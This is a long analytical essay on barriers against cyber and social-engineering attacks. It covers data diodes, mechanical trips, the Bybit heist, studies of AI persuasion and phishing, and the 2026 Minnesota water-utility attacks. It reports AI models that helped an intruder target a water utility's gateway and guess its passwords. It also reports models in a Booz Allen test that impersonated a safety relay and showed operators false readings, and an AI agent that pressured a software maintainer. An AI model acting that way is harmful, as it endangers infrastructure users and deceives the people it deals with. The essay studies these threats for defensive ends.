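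One of the proposed changes would weaken an air gap. Operators must currently keep sensitive details of a plant's security on standalone computers. Under the proposal, staff could view these details from networked computers if the system storing them had approved security controls. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission argues that the present rule burdens reactor designers and does not fit a design basis threat that focuses on attackers other than governments. The second argument weakens as AI gives small groups skills that only governments used to have.

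### How light enforces the direction

In an optical data diode, the sending computer turns each bit into a pulse of current, or the absence of one. The current passes through a laser or a light-emitting diode (LED), where electrons drop to a lower energy level and give off the difference as light. The light travels along a glass fibre to a photodiode, a semiconductor that absorbs it. This frees electrons, which an electric field inside the photodiode sweeps out as a current. An amplifier turns the pulses of current back into bits.

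An ordinary fibre link has a light source and a sensor at each end, but a data diode has only a light source at the plant's end and only a sensor at the receiving end. The components are not perfectly one-way, since an LED produces a small current when light shines on it. But the plant's end has no amplifier to measure that current, and the receiving circuit cannot make its photodiode emit light. An inspector can confirm this by examining a few components, which is much easier than checking all the software in a firewall.

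The missing return path complicates file transfers. When one computer sends a file to another, the receiver normally acknowledges each part and the sender repeats anything that went missing. With a diode, a computer on the plant's side has to acknowledge the data itself, then send it through the diode without confirmation to a second computer, which reassembles it. The first computer can send everything several times to make up for losses. If it sends three copies and one packet in a thousand goes missing at random, all three copies of a packet will be lost only once in a billion times. But if the receiving computer is switched off for an hour, the repeats are lost as well, and the sender cannot detect the loss.

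A diode also carries false readings as readily as true ones. If somebody brings in malware on a memory stick, the malware can send head office normal readings for a pump that is destroying itself. It can also send out the plant's secrets, because an outward link only keeps commands from coming in.

### Protections with nothing to reprogram

A relief valve opens without any command. A spring presses a metal disc over a hole in a pipe or tank. If the hole has an area of 10 square centimetres and the spring pushes with 1,000 newtons, the disc lifts when the pressure inside exceeds the pressure outside by more than 10 bar. At Natanz, by contrast, the release valves depended on controllers that Stuxnet had taken over.

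A hard-wired interlock puts a switch directly into the circuit that powers a machine. A microwave oven stops when somebody opens the door because switches there break the circuit, and nothing on the control panel can change that. A float switch in a tank can likewise cut the power to a pump before the tank runs dry.

Many motors have a local key switch. In the "local" position, it disconnects the wires that carry remote commands, so only somebody standing next to the motor can start it. However, some key switches only signal their position to the software. In 2017, attackers planted malware called Triton in safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers had keys meant to prevent reprogramming, but staff had left them in the "program" position. Once installed, Triton's code let the attackers change a controller's memory whatever the position of the key.

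### A turbine with a hostile controller

Steam drives a power station's turbine, and the generator attached to it resists as long as the grid is drawing power. If a breaker disconnects the generator, the resistance disappears and the turbine speeds up until something shuts off the steam or the turbine breaks apart.

A mechanical overspeed trip is a bolt in the turbine's shaft, with its centre of mass slightly off the axis. A spring holds the bolt in while the shaft's rotation pushes it out with a force of *mω*²*r*, where *m* is the bolt's mass, *ω* the shaft's speed in radians per second and *r* the distance from the axis to the bolt's centre of mass. For a 100-gram bolt one centimetre off the axis, the force is 142 newtons at the normal speed of 3,600 revolutions per minute and 172 newtons at 3,960, or 110% of normal. If engineers set the spring to hold back 172 newtons, the bolt shoots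 out just above that speed and hits a lever. The lever releases the oil pressure that keeps the steam valves open, and other springs slam the valves shut.

Suppose an attacker has taken over the turbine's controller and opens the breaker while holding the steam valves wide open. Suppose also that at normal speed the rotor stores as much energy as the turbine produces in five seconds, and that it breaks apart at 150% of that speed. Stored energy is proportional to the square of speed, so the rotor takes 5(*x*² − 1) seconds to reach *x* times its normal speed. If the valves take a quarter of a second to close, the two designs compare as follows.

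| Seconds after the breaker opens | Trip in the controller's software | Mechanical trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 110% of normal speed, and the controller ignores it | 110% of normal speed, and the bolt hits the lever |
| 1.3 | 112%, still accelerating | 112%, with the steam valves shut |
| 6.25 | 150%, and the rotor breaks apart | Slowing down |

If the only trip is in software, the controller can also show the operators a steady 3,600 revolutions per minute. They have about six seconds to hear that something is wrong and shut off the steam by hand. The attacker's skill doesn't affect when the bolt in a mechanical trip moves.

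Many newer turbines use a separate electronic trip, which is more accurate and easier to test. It gives similar protection against a hostile controller if nobody can reprogram it over the network.

### Starting from the worst outcome

An overspeed trip does not protect a generator from every kind of damage. In a 2007 test called Aurora, researchers at the US government's Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a large diesel generator by repeatedly opening and closing its breaker so that it reconnected out of step with the grid. Each time, the grid wrenched the generator's shaft back into step.

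The laboratory later developed a method called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering to find dangers like this before an attacker does. Engineers assume that the attacker is already inside the network and decide which events their organisation could not tolerate. They trace all the equipment, suppliers and people that each event would involve, then plan the attack themselves, including the information it would require. Finally, they look for a design change that would prevent the event or limit the damage. For the Aurora attack, this could be a relay with no network connection that lets the breaker close only when the generator and the grid are in step.

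Cyber-informed engineering is the broader practice of considering cyberattacks whenever engineers design equipment. It still depends on intelligence, because an attacker with a better AI might think of a disaster that the engineers missed. But once the engineers have made a particular disaster physically impossible, even an attacker with a better AI can't cause it.

Congress took an interest in these ideas after hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 people in Ukraine in December 2015. Crews restored power within hours by going to the substations and closing breakers by hand. In 2019, Congress passed the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act as part of a defence law. The act authorised $10 million for a two-year pilot at the national laboratories to study how to isolate the most important parts of the grid, including with analogue devices and manual controls.

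The law mostly produced documents. A task force listed the main types of weakness in industrial control systems, and in 2022 the Department of Energy published a national strategy for cyber-informed engineering. Neither requires a utility to install a manual backstop, so the law seems to have spread the idea more than it changed the grid.

New reactors offer a better opportunity because designers can include these protections from the start. Sandia National Laboratories' *Design of Defensive Cybersecurity Architectures for Sodium Fast Reactors* (2026) describes how to sort a reactor's systems into security zones early in the design process. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's draft guide *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) tells applicants to solve security problems through design where possible.

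### When know-how stops being scarce

Most industrial plants have also been protected because few attackers know how to damage them. Kaspersky, a security company, reviewed about forty attacks on industrial organisations from the second quarter of 2026. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* concludes from the review that attackers must understand the machinery to cause real destruction rather than a nuisance. Sending a command to a controller has been easy for years, but it is hard to know which command will break something.

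At an Israeli food producer, an intruder with the necessary knowledge fixed several refrigeration valves open, and liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them. ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, had a working routine for spreading on USB drives, but its routine for opening valves was unfinished, and a mistake in the code made it delete itself. By contrast, fast16, an old sabotage program that corrupts engineering calculations, has a trigger that very few people would have known to write. It responds only to simulations in which a material is compressed beyond 30 grams per cubic centimetre, a density that uranium reaches in a nuclear weapon.

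AI can supply some of this knowledge. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an intruder used commercial AI models to break into Mexican government networks, including the Monterrey water utility's. The intruder was looking for data to steal until Anthropic's model Claude identified a gateway to the industrial equipment as a valuable target. Claude then tried and failed to guess the passwords, and investigators found no sign that the intruder got through. This is evidence that AI can identify a target, but it doesn't show that AI can work out how to wreck one.

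Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* describes a test by the consulting firm Booz Allen on an isolated copy of a factory network with hundreds of devices, including real controllers and a robotic arm. The testers told frontier AI models nothing about the plant except the address ranges of its networks. The models met all eight objectives, and in the last one they took control of the arm and moved it. In one run, they went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. The models needed human approval before any physical action.

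One model noticed that a protective relay, a device that trips breakers during electrical faults, was repeatedly trying to contact a partner device that did not respond. The model identified the relay as important for safety and worked out how to impersonate the partner. In another test, a model found that a single gateway had open connections to 14 industrial devices and that it could send them commands while showing operators false information.

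The models mostly relied on default passwords and the devices' normal commands, so a better-run plant would have been harder to attack. Firewalls and other security software slowed them down, but the models often found another route. On one run, a local setting blocked a remote attempt to start a motor. A more capable model would have done no better if that setting was a switch that disconnects the remote wiring, but if it was only a value in the motor drive's memory, a model might eventually have found a way to change it.

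The need to know how to wreck a plant is therefore a barrier that depends on the attacker's intelligence, and it is likely to get weaker. An interlock could have protected the refrigeration compressors even from an expert. A float switch wired into their power supply could have stopped them when liquid began to collect in front of them, whatever the valve positions.

### A safe plant that produces nothing

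The food producer would still have had no refrigeration. Most mechanical protections work by stopping a machine, and an attacker who only wants to interrupt a service can trigger them deliberately. With control of the breaker and the steam valves, the attacker in the turbine example can trip the turbine every time the operators restart it. Attackers recently put a gas-turbine plant in the UK out of action for four days, according to Help Net Security. A town can lose electricity for that long even if the turbine is undamaged, although the operators can then restart it without waiting for a new rotor.

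Each device also responds to one hazard that somebody foresaw. An overspeed bolt would not have reacted when Stuxnet slowed the centrifuges at Natanz almost to a standstill, and a relief valve does nothing about a poisonous chemical at normal pressure.

A device can also be set wrongly, or stick after years without moving. Regular testing helps, but operators sometimes have to disable one protection to test something else. In November 1991, during a routine test at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, a worker was holding a lever that kept the turbine's mechanical trip from acting, and valves in the other protection system had stuck. The turbine reached about 160% of its normal speed and threw pieces of its blades through the casing.

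## The Bybit theft and the people who hold the keys

The worker who held back the turbine's trip at Salem was carrying out an authorised test. Nearly every barrier has somebody who is allowed to open it or switch it off, and an attacker who cannot break the barrier can try to get that person to do it. In February 2025 thieves used this method to take about $1.5 billion from an offline wallet at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) blames a North Korean group it calls TraderTraitor.

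### Three genuine signatures

Whoever holds the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend its contents by signing a transaction. Exchanges keep some money in a "hot" wallet connected to the internet, for daily withdrawals, and the rest in a "cold" wallet whose keys stay on offline devices. Bybit's cold wallet was a program on the Ethereum blockchain that carried out a transaction only after at least three authorised people had signed it. These signers prepared and reviewed transactions on a website run by another company, Safe.

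The thieves started with Safe. On 4 February one of its developers downloaded a program that appeared to simulate stock investments, probably after being tricked into it, according to Cyware's *Safe{Wallet} Confirms North Korean TraderTraitor Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025). This gave the thieves control of the developer's laptop. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) quotes Safe as saying that the thieves then avoided the second login check by stealing session tokens, which a cloud service uses to recognise a user who has already logged in. On 19 February they replaced a file on Safe's website with an altered copy, according to the investigators quoted by The Daily Hodl (2025). The site went on working normally for almost two days.

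On 21 February Bybit's staff began a routine transfer from the cold wallet to the hot one. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, worked out what happened next from the altered file. When a Bybit signer tried to sign, the code saved a copy of the real transaction and sent a different one to be signed. Once it had the signature, it restored the original details. The next signer therefore probably saw an ordinary transfer waiting for approval, and the code swapped the transaction again.

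The substitute transaction changed the wallet's rules without moving any money. Bybit's wallet was a short program that looked up the address of a longer one containing its rules, including the rule about signatures. The substitute made the wallet run a small program written by the thieves as if it were part of the wallet, and that program changed the address to one containing the thieves' rules. They then emptied the wallet of 401,347 ether and other assets.

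Bybit's signers themselves approved the thieves' instruction. Their signatures were genuine, and the wallet checked them correctly before it acted. The thieves didn't have to break a cipher, so longer keys would have made no difference. Keeping the keys offline didn't help either. Stuxnet was similarly carried into Natanz by somebody with a reason to be there.

The signers did have a chance to notice. A hardware wallet, a small device that stores a key and signs with it, has its own screen, which a website cannot alter. Rivas and colleagues don't know which devices Bybit used, but they compared how the real and substitute transactions would look on typical ones. Both appeared mostly as long strings of digits and letters. The most important difference was a field that showed 1 instead of 0, and Bybit had signed a legitimate transaction with a 1 there in January. Some devices would have shown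 even less.

The security firm Sygnia found no sign of a break-in at Bybit and traced the malicious code to the wallet provider Safe, according to DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*. Bybit required three people to approve a transfer, but the thieves changed what all three saw by compromising one developer's laptop. On the day of the theft, Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) had suggested that the thieves had compromised several signers' devices.

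### Bribes, threats and patience

Attackers can also get help from insiders who cooperate knowingly. In May 2025 another exchange, Coinbase, disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas customer-support staff to copy customers' data. Other attackers use force. In January 2025 kidnappers in France seized David Balland, a co-founder of the hardware-wallet company Ledger, and demanded a ransom in cryptocurrency.

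The best-known patient attack was on xz Utils, a set of free compression tools included in most versions of Linux. A single volunteer had maintained it for years. From 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan sent him useful improvements, while other accounts, probably part of the same operation, complained that he was too slow and urged him to share control, which he eventually did. In early 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor that would have let the attacker run commands on many servers. Andres Freund, an engineer, discovered it that March, before it had reached most of those servers, while investigating why logins were taking half a second longer than usual. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

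An operation like this takes years of a person's attention, which has limited how many maintainers an attacker could befriend at once. AI may remove that limit. *Artificial Influence* (2023) points out that an AI system doesn't tire and can keep talking for as long as the other person wants. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had pressured a software maintainer, who refused to comply.

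### How persuasive AI systems are

AI systems can already persuade people better than human experts can in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI model arguing for it, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who were paid to prepare for about eight hours. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points further than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

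In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7p. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21p.

The AI models' advantage seems to come from the volume of information they produce. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to the debaters' length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, whether or not the claims were true, and people were bad at noticing false ones. A company could therefore remove some of an AI's advantage by letting its approvers receive only a few short messages from outside,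 though the AI would still be about as persuasive as a champion debater.

The models' effect mostly wore off in the first three experiments, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months among people who answered a follow-up survey. That is somewhat reassuring for elections but less so for an exchange, because a thief needs a signer to believe something only until the signer has signed. The experiments also didn't test whether months of repeated conversations build up a larger effect, which matters for cases like xz Utils.

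Phishing experiments come closer to a real attack. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, sent emails to 101 volunteers who were expecting targeted marketing. Of those sent an ordinary scam email, 12% clicked the link. The rate was 54% both for emails by human experts and for emails that AI models from 2024 had researched and written without help. With about 25 people in each group, these rates are rough.

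*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested 7,741 employees of a German university that had warned them to expect phishing. About 10% clicked in emails that AI models had personalised from web searches, compared with about 4% for generic emails. The rate was 24% for 100 emails on which a senior researcher spent seven minutes each. The AI emails cost about three cents each. The models were small enough for an attacker to run privately, so a better model might close the gap with the researcher's emails.

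Personal details do not always help the attacker. In *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), 180 American workers rated emails they knew were simulated. The odds that they would say they'd click rose by 28% with each extra layer of information about their workplace, but wrong or vague details made them suspicious. Czybik and colleagues found that the people with the most information about them online were the least likely to click, apparently because the models departed from the facts when given too many.

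Software can catch some of these messages. One of the models tested by Heiding and colleagues correctly identified 97% of 381 emails with no false alarms. But the German university's commercial filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails in a test by Czybik and colleagues. Like other filters, both are subject to capability lag.

### From a click to an approval

None of these studies measured how often trained staff approve something disastrous under a strict procedure. Clicking a link is one person's decision and takes a second, while a signer at an exchange is supposed to check the details and knows that colleagues will check them too. A £1 donation is a much smaller decision than a transfer of millions. Better experiments would be hard to justify. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) notes that even sending realistic phishing emails to their targets raises substantial ethical concerns, and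 no ethics board would let researchers threaten a signer's family or spend two years befriending an engineer under a false name.

The studies are more informative about places where any one employee can let an attacker in. Suppose an attacker emails 30 people and each decides independently whether to click. At a 10% click rate, the chance that at least one clicks is 96%. At the 4% rate for generic emails, it is still 71%, so an attacker who can try enough people doesn't need to be very persuasive.

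The arithmetic reverses if several people must all agree. Vermeer and Heitzenrater's example had three independent approvers, each with a one-in-ten chance of falling for a deception. The approvers at Bybit all relied on the same website, so they were not independent, and in the extreme case a false screen that fooled one of them would fool the others too.

| How the three approvers check | Chance of fooling all three in one attempt | Chance of at least one success in 52 weekly attempts |
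|---|---|---|
| Each has a separate source of information | 0.1% | 5% |
| Two read the same false screen and one checks separately | 1% | 41% |
| All three read the same false screen | 10% | 99.6% |

Adding a fourth approver who checks a separate source would cut the first figure to 0.01%, while adding one who reads the same false screen would leave the last figure at 10%. Bybit would therefore have gained more from giving one signer a different way to check than from adding signers.

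The right-hand column assumes that the attacker can keep trying, but if one approver notices a false request and raises the alarm, the company can stop all approvals until it finds the cause. People don't always raise the alarm, though. In the study by Francia and colleagues, among workers who did not intend to click, those who saw more personalised emails were less likely to report them and more likely just to delete them, which would leave their colleagues unwarned.

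Adding approvers also works less well against a more persuasive attacker. If an attacker had a 50% chance of fooling each approver, they would get past three independent approvers one time in eight, and it would take ten to bring the chance below one in a thousand. At 90%, it would take 66. The protection from an approval rule therefore depends partly on the attacker's intelligence, whereas an extra bit in a key is worth no less against a cleverer attacker.

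### Limiting what a signature can do

A two-person rule can be enforced physically. In an American missile launch centre, two officers have to turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. This stops an officer who has gone mad or taken a bribe. It gives much less protection against a forged order, because both officers read the same message.

An independent display is meant to solve that problem. It has to get its information by a separate route and present it in a form people can understand. The hardware wallets at Bybit may have met the first condition, but not the second. Rivas and colleagues think a simpler wallet, built only for the transfers Bybit needed, could have shown the signers readable messages. A device that displayed "replace this wallet's rules" would have given them a real chance to refuse.

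Delays help against force as well as deception. In the 1870s American banks began fitting their vaults with time locks because robbers had been forcing cashiers to open the vaults at night. With a time lock, the cashier could not open the vault before morning, so there was little point in threatening him. If Bybit's wallet had delayed every change to its own rules by a day, staff could have discovered the substitution and cancelled it, but only if someone had checked the pending change somewhere other than Safe's website.

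A spending limit caps the loss. Suppose the wallet cannot act without a key held on a chip, and the chip will not sign for more than $15 million a day. Thieves who had fooled every signer would then have needed a hundred days to take $1.5 billion. But the substitute transaction at Bybit was for an amount of zero, so a chip that only added up amounts would have signed it. The chip would also need a list of permitted actions, such as ordinary transfers to the company's own hot wallet, and would have to reject everything else. As long as nobody can change its rules remotely, no argument, however good, can get the chip to sign a transaction they forbid.

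A company can also make its approvers much harder to bribe or befriend by keeping their names private and giving them no outside email or telephone. This would not have prevented the Bybit theft, because the thieves got in through a developer at a supplier. Developers are harder to isolate because they have to download other people's code, and the volunteers who maintain free software have to accept contributions from strangers.

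### Are people always the weakest point?

Many security companies drew the pessimistic conclusion from Bybit that attackers will always target people, and that better mathematics or hardware only makes them do so sooner. Check Point Research's *The Bybit Incident* says that wallets like Bybit's are not secure if attackers can deceive the signers. Hacken's *Bybit Hack Investigation* reports that the company counted 67 incidents in the second quarter of 2026, with losses of $764 million, and attributed 88% to operational failures, a broad category.

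Francia and colleagues reject the description of people as "the weakest link", because workload, time pressure and poor defences all affect whether someone falls for a phishing email. Czybik and colleagues accept that some employees will always click on phishing links. They recommend technical controls that limit the damage, such as giving each account only the access its owner needs, and call these the most reliable protection.

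Training won't make people impossible to fool, and AI will probably make it easier to fool them, but one mistake doesn't have to be a disaster. Bybit's signers made a mistake that was hard to avoid with the information they had. It cost $1.5 billion because three signatures were enough to authorise any action, including removing the wallet's own rules.

Procedure can make people's gullibility matter much less when a system has few legitimate uses and they are predictable. A cold wallet needs to send money to one or two places, and a pump needs to run within a certain range of speeds. A list of permitted actions is much harder to write for a software maintainer, whose job is to judge new code, so a patient and likeable stranger is still a serious threat there.

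Somebody also has to be able to change the limits. An exchange would rarely need to change its cold wallet's rules in a hurry, so it could require a week's notice and a visit to a vault first. An electricity company might have to override a limit within minutes during a storm. If it gives its engineers a way to do that, an attacker can phone one of them and invent an emergency to get the limit overridden.

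## Minnesota's water utilities and the pressure to stay connected

Water utilities also give their engineers remote access. Many small utilities attach a cellular modem to a pump's controller so that somebody can restart the pump from home. In July 2026 attackers searched for controllers like these across the United States, and Minnesota was the first state to report a wave of attacks.

### What happened on 26 and 27 July

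On the morning of Monday 27 July, staff in Braham, a rural city north of Minneapolis, noticed that the well supplying the water tower was malfunctioning. They isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in about 90 minutes, according to CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems*. Nobody lost water, because the tower holds about two days' supply. South St. Paul also kept its water running by switching to manual operation.

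The state counted more than 30 affected community water systems. "Affected" means that investigators found evidence of malicious activity at each one, not that 30 towns lost their water, according to FOX 9's *Cyberattack targets 30+ water systems in Minnesota*.

On 30 July the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported incidents at utilities in at least seven states since 27 July. According to the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), the attackers reached two models of Rockwell controller over the internet. They changed each controller's IP address, the number that identifies it on a network, so the utility's other equipment could no longer find it. They also turned on password protection and set their own passwords, which suggests that some controllers had no password before the attack.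 Some utilities lost water pressure or had flooding. Low pressure is a health risk because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American infrastructure from hackers, issued an alert the same day. CISA (2026) said the attacks had led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation, but did not say where. Minnesota said none of its cities had asked residents to change how they used their water.

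The total had grown by August, when CISA reported that attackers had hit more than 100 internet-exposed water systems during July, usually through controllers connected directly to cellular modems (SC Media, *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA*). Many had no firewall or gateway in between (Paganini, 2026, *CISA Warns Water Utilities*).

Most of this was vandalism that a competent operator could undo, but some of it may have been more dangerous. At least one organisation told the FBI that someone had altered the programs in its controllers at several sites. Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026) reports that a wider CISA advisory describes attackers disabling shutdown and alarm logic without the operators knowing. A float switch wired into a pump's power supply would still work after such a change.

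### Who did it

Iran is the main suspect, but the US government had not formally accused it by 19 August. Iran was at war with the United States, and EPA (2026) and other agencies had warned in April that hackers affiliated with Iran were disrupting equipment at American water systems. US intelligence agencies are confident that Iran's Revolutionary Guard was responsible, according to two people cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (2026). They said the agencies had held back partly because they still disagreed about which group within the Guard did it. One added that officials may not want to contradict President Trump, who had blamed Minnesota and said he did not believe Iran was involved.

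Two hacking groups linked to Iran, APT IRAN and CyberAv3ngers, have claimed the Minnesota attack. The security company Tenable already suspected CyberAv3ngers because the group had often attacked small water utilities, according to Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities*. But hackers sometimes claim attacks they didn't carry out, and investigators also considered whether the attackers were posing as Iranian. The method gives little evidence of who was responsible, because almost anyone can change the settings of a controller that has no password.

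### Why the controllers were reachable

The United States has more than 144,000 public water systems, about 50,000 of which supply residents year-round, according to Axios' *Cyberattacks expose U.S. water vulnerabilities* (2026). Axios' *Cyberattacks against U.S. water supply inspire policymakers, system operators* (2023) quotes an industry representative as saying that 93% of systems serve fewer than 3,000 people. A small utility typically has one to three technical employees, who each do several jobs and rely heavily on contractors, according to MeriTalk's *Compute Demand Raises Stakes for Water Utility Cybersecurity* (2026).

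These few people have to keep track of pressure, chlorine and tank levels at all hours, at wells and pumping stations that may be miles apart. A modem saves them most of the driving. It also lets the contractor service controllers remotely, so a maintenance contract may include a modem. The FBI found that several victims had similar networks set up by outside companies, so an attack that worked on one customer could work on another.

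Utilities don't always know that a modem is there. CISA warned even well-run utilities to check for unrecorded modems added by operators, vendors or installers, since routine scans may miss them too. One security executive told SC Media that finding every exposed device, rebuilding remote access and checking every controller can take days or weeks.

A utility can refuse to connect its controls to the internet. Cedar Rapids, Iowa, whose water system serves about 135,000 people, has done so, and this largely protected it in July. Its utilities director, Roy Hesemann, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that several people had recommended connecting the system to the outside world and that he had always said no. A city of that size can afford staff to visit its equipment, but a town of 300 would find that harder.

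### A budget for a small utility

How much harder depends on what replaces the modem. Suppose a town's water utility has 1,200 customers who each pay $500 a year, giving it an income of $600,000. It has six unattended sites, and an hour of a worker's time costs $45, including benefits and a vehicle. These figures and the ones below are illustrative assumptions, not data from a real utility.

- A modem costs $30 a month at each site.
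- A private cellular connection costs $50 a month at each site, and a contractor charges $6,000 a year to run a secure gateway that checks who is connecting.
- A data diode costs $5,000 at each site and lasts ten years. It sends readings out through an ordinary modem, and staff make 100 two-hour trips a year to change settings by hand.
- With no connection at all, one worker spends three hours every day visiting all six sites.

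| Arrangement | Cost per year | Cost per customer |
|---|---|---|
| Modem attached directly to the controller | $2,160 | $2 |
| Remote access through a secure gateway | $9,600 | $8 |
| Readings go out through a diode, nothing comes in | $14,160 | $12 |
| No connection, daily rounds | $49,275 | $41 |
| A worker at every site, day and night | $2,365,200 | $1,971 |

The utility can isolate its sites without staffing them all around the clock, which would cost nearly four times its income, because the pumps can mostly run automatically. For example, a pressure switch at the well can start the pump when the tower runs low, without any message from the tower, because each metre of water in the tower adds about a tenth of a bar to the pressure in the pipes below.

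The diode's price is the most doubtful assumption, but diodes would cost less than daily rounds at any price up to about $63,000 each. The number of trips matters more if the equipment is old and often needs adjusting.

### Who pays and who loses

In this example the diodes cost the utility $12,000 a year more than the bare modems, but they lower its risk of an attack. In September 2024 ransomware hit the water utility in Arkansas City, Kansas. The attack never affected the water supply, but it cost the city $60,000 for investigators and lawyers and $105,000 to replace equipment, plus overtime, according to HPPR's *Kansas lawmakers hear about efforts to secure utilities* (2026).

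If an attack costs the utility $165,000, spending $12,000 a year on diodes to prevent it is worthwhile for the utility only if the attack would otherwise happen at least once every 14 years or so. If the attack also forces a boil-water notice that costs restaurants, schools and clinics $1 million between them, the diodes are worthwhile for the town as a whole even if the attack would happen only once in 97 years. So if attacks would happen between once in 14 years and once in 97 years, the town would benefit from isolation but the utility would lose money on it.

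The true attack rate is hard to estimate. A hundred attacks among 50,000 community systems is 0.2%, and July was an unusually bad month. But the attackers chose systems with exposed controllers, so those systems faced a much higher risk than average.

Towns own most small utilities, which weakens the argument a little, because the people who would lose from an attack also elect the council. But they see their water bills every month and may never experience an attack. A representative of Pennsylvania's municipal authorities told state lawmakers that cybersecurity now competes for money with "pipes, pumps and capital improvements", according to PhillyVoice's *Utility executives and cybersecurity experts warn Pa. lawmakers of growing threats* (2026). Some of the losses would also fall on people outside the town, such as the users of a data centre that the town supplies with cooling water.

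### Rules and subsidies

When the people who pay for a protection are not the ones who benefit, a government can require it or help pay for it. In March 2023 the EPA told states to look for cybersecurity weaknesses in water systems and plan fixes. Arkansas, Iowa, Missouri and industry groups sued, arguing that the EPA had exceeded its powers and burdened small towns. A federal appeals court halted the measure, and the EPA withdrew it. In 2024 the agency reported that about 70% of the utilities federal officials had inspected over the previous year violated standards meant to prevent intrusions, according to CBS News' *Cyberattacks on water systems are increasing, EPA warns*.

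One of the utilities attacked in July 2026 was in western Arkansas. Some experts told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the EPA's rule might have prevented the attack. That is plausible, because an inspector would almost certainly find a controller open to the internet if somebody had recorded the modem. The newspaper reports that Indiana, Maryland and New York require water systems to assess their cyber risks, and that authorities knew of no July attacks there. This is weak evidence that such laws work, because attackers picking twelve of the fifty states at random would have missed all three about 43% of the time.

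The attacks changed the industry's position. In February 2026, water utilities asked the Senate for more money but not more regulation, according to The Bond Buyer. By August, their largest association, AWWA (2026), was supporting a bill to create an independent body that would write minimum requirements under the EPA's supervision.

Two senators also proposed the Water Cyber Shield Act, according to The Record's *Senate Democrats introduce bill to distribute $300 million annually*. It would let the EPA regulate the cybersecurity of water systems and provide $300 million a year for improvements. Divided equally among the 50,000 community systems, this comes to $6,000 each, about half the extra cost of the diodes in the example. Small systems would get priority, according to Route Fifty's *States, feds scramble to prevent more water cyberattacks* (2026), so their share could be larger, but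 wastewater systems would need some of the money too.

The Water Watch Center, run by volunteer groups and the rural water association, already offers direct support to utilities that serve fewer than 10,000 people. In Texas, the White House is testing a free six-month programme called Project Watershed 250, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *White House Launches Pilot Program in Texas* (2026). But the administration has also cut cyber specialists at the Department of Homeland Security and has not asked to renew a programme of security grants to states.

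### The case for staying connected

Water utilities are part of a wider move to connect industrial equipment. In spring 2026 the internet-scanning company Censys found 5,219 exposed Rockwell devices, nearly 3,900 of them in the United States, according to the security blog infosecge (2026). That figure covers one manufacturer across every industry, so it can't be used as a total for water systems or for exposed controllers.

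Many of these connections exist for good reasons. If a sewage pump fails on a Friday evening and nobody is monitoring it, the first sign may be a flooded street. Security can depend on connection too. In November CISA advised organisations to install updates promptly and to send their records of computer activity to a separate, protected system where defenders can watch for break-ins. Both take longer when somebody has to drive to the site.

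The argument is stronger for monitoring than for updates. Readings and records only need to travel outwards, so a diode can carry them. Updates have to come in, but they are less urgent for a controller that no outsider can reach, and installing one may mean stopping a pump. Some older controllers also have flaws that no update can fix, which leaves isolation as the main protection.

Monitoring also helps only if somebody responds in time. The Arkansas City intruders had been in the plant for three or four days before the ransom note appeared, long enough for a good monitoring service to catch them. Newer attacks can be much faster. The Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At "Machine Speed"* (2026) reports that some attackers using an AI tool called ARTEX went from choosing a target to having privileged access in under three hours. Arkansas City has only one person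 on its IT team, who cannot be available to respond at all hours.

CISA's July alert recommended keeping remote access but routing it through a gateway or an encrypted private connection. This would probably have stopped the July attackers, who were taking over controllers that anyone could reach. But a gateway is software, and an attacker with a better AI may find a flaw in it before the utility patches it. In the example, a diode costs each customer about $4 a year more than a gateway, but blocking commands from the network no longer depends on patching flaws before an attacker finds them.

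### Attackers with time for everyone

Being unimportant used to give small utilities some protection. Chris Harris, who runs the Arkansas Rural Water Association, says most people in a town of 300 cannot see why Iran would be concerned with them.

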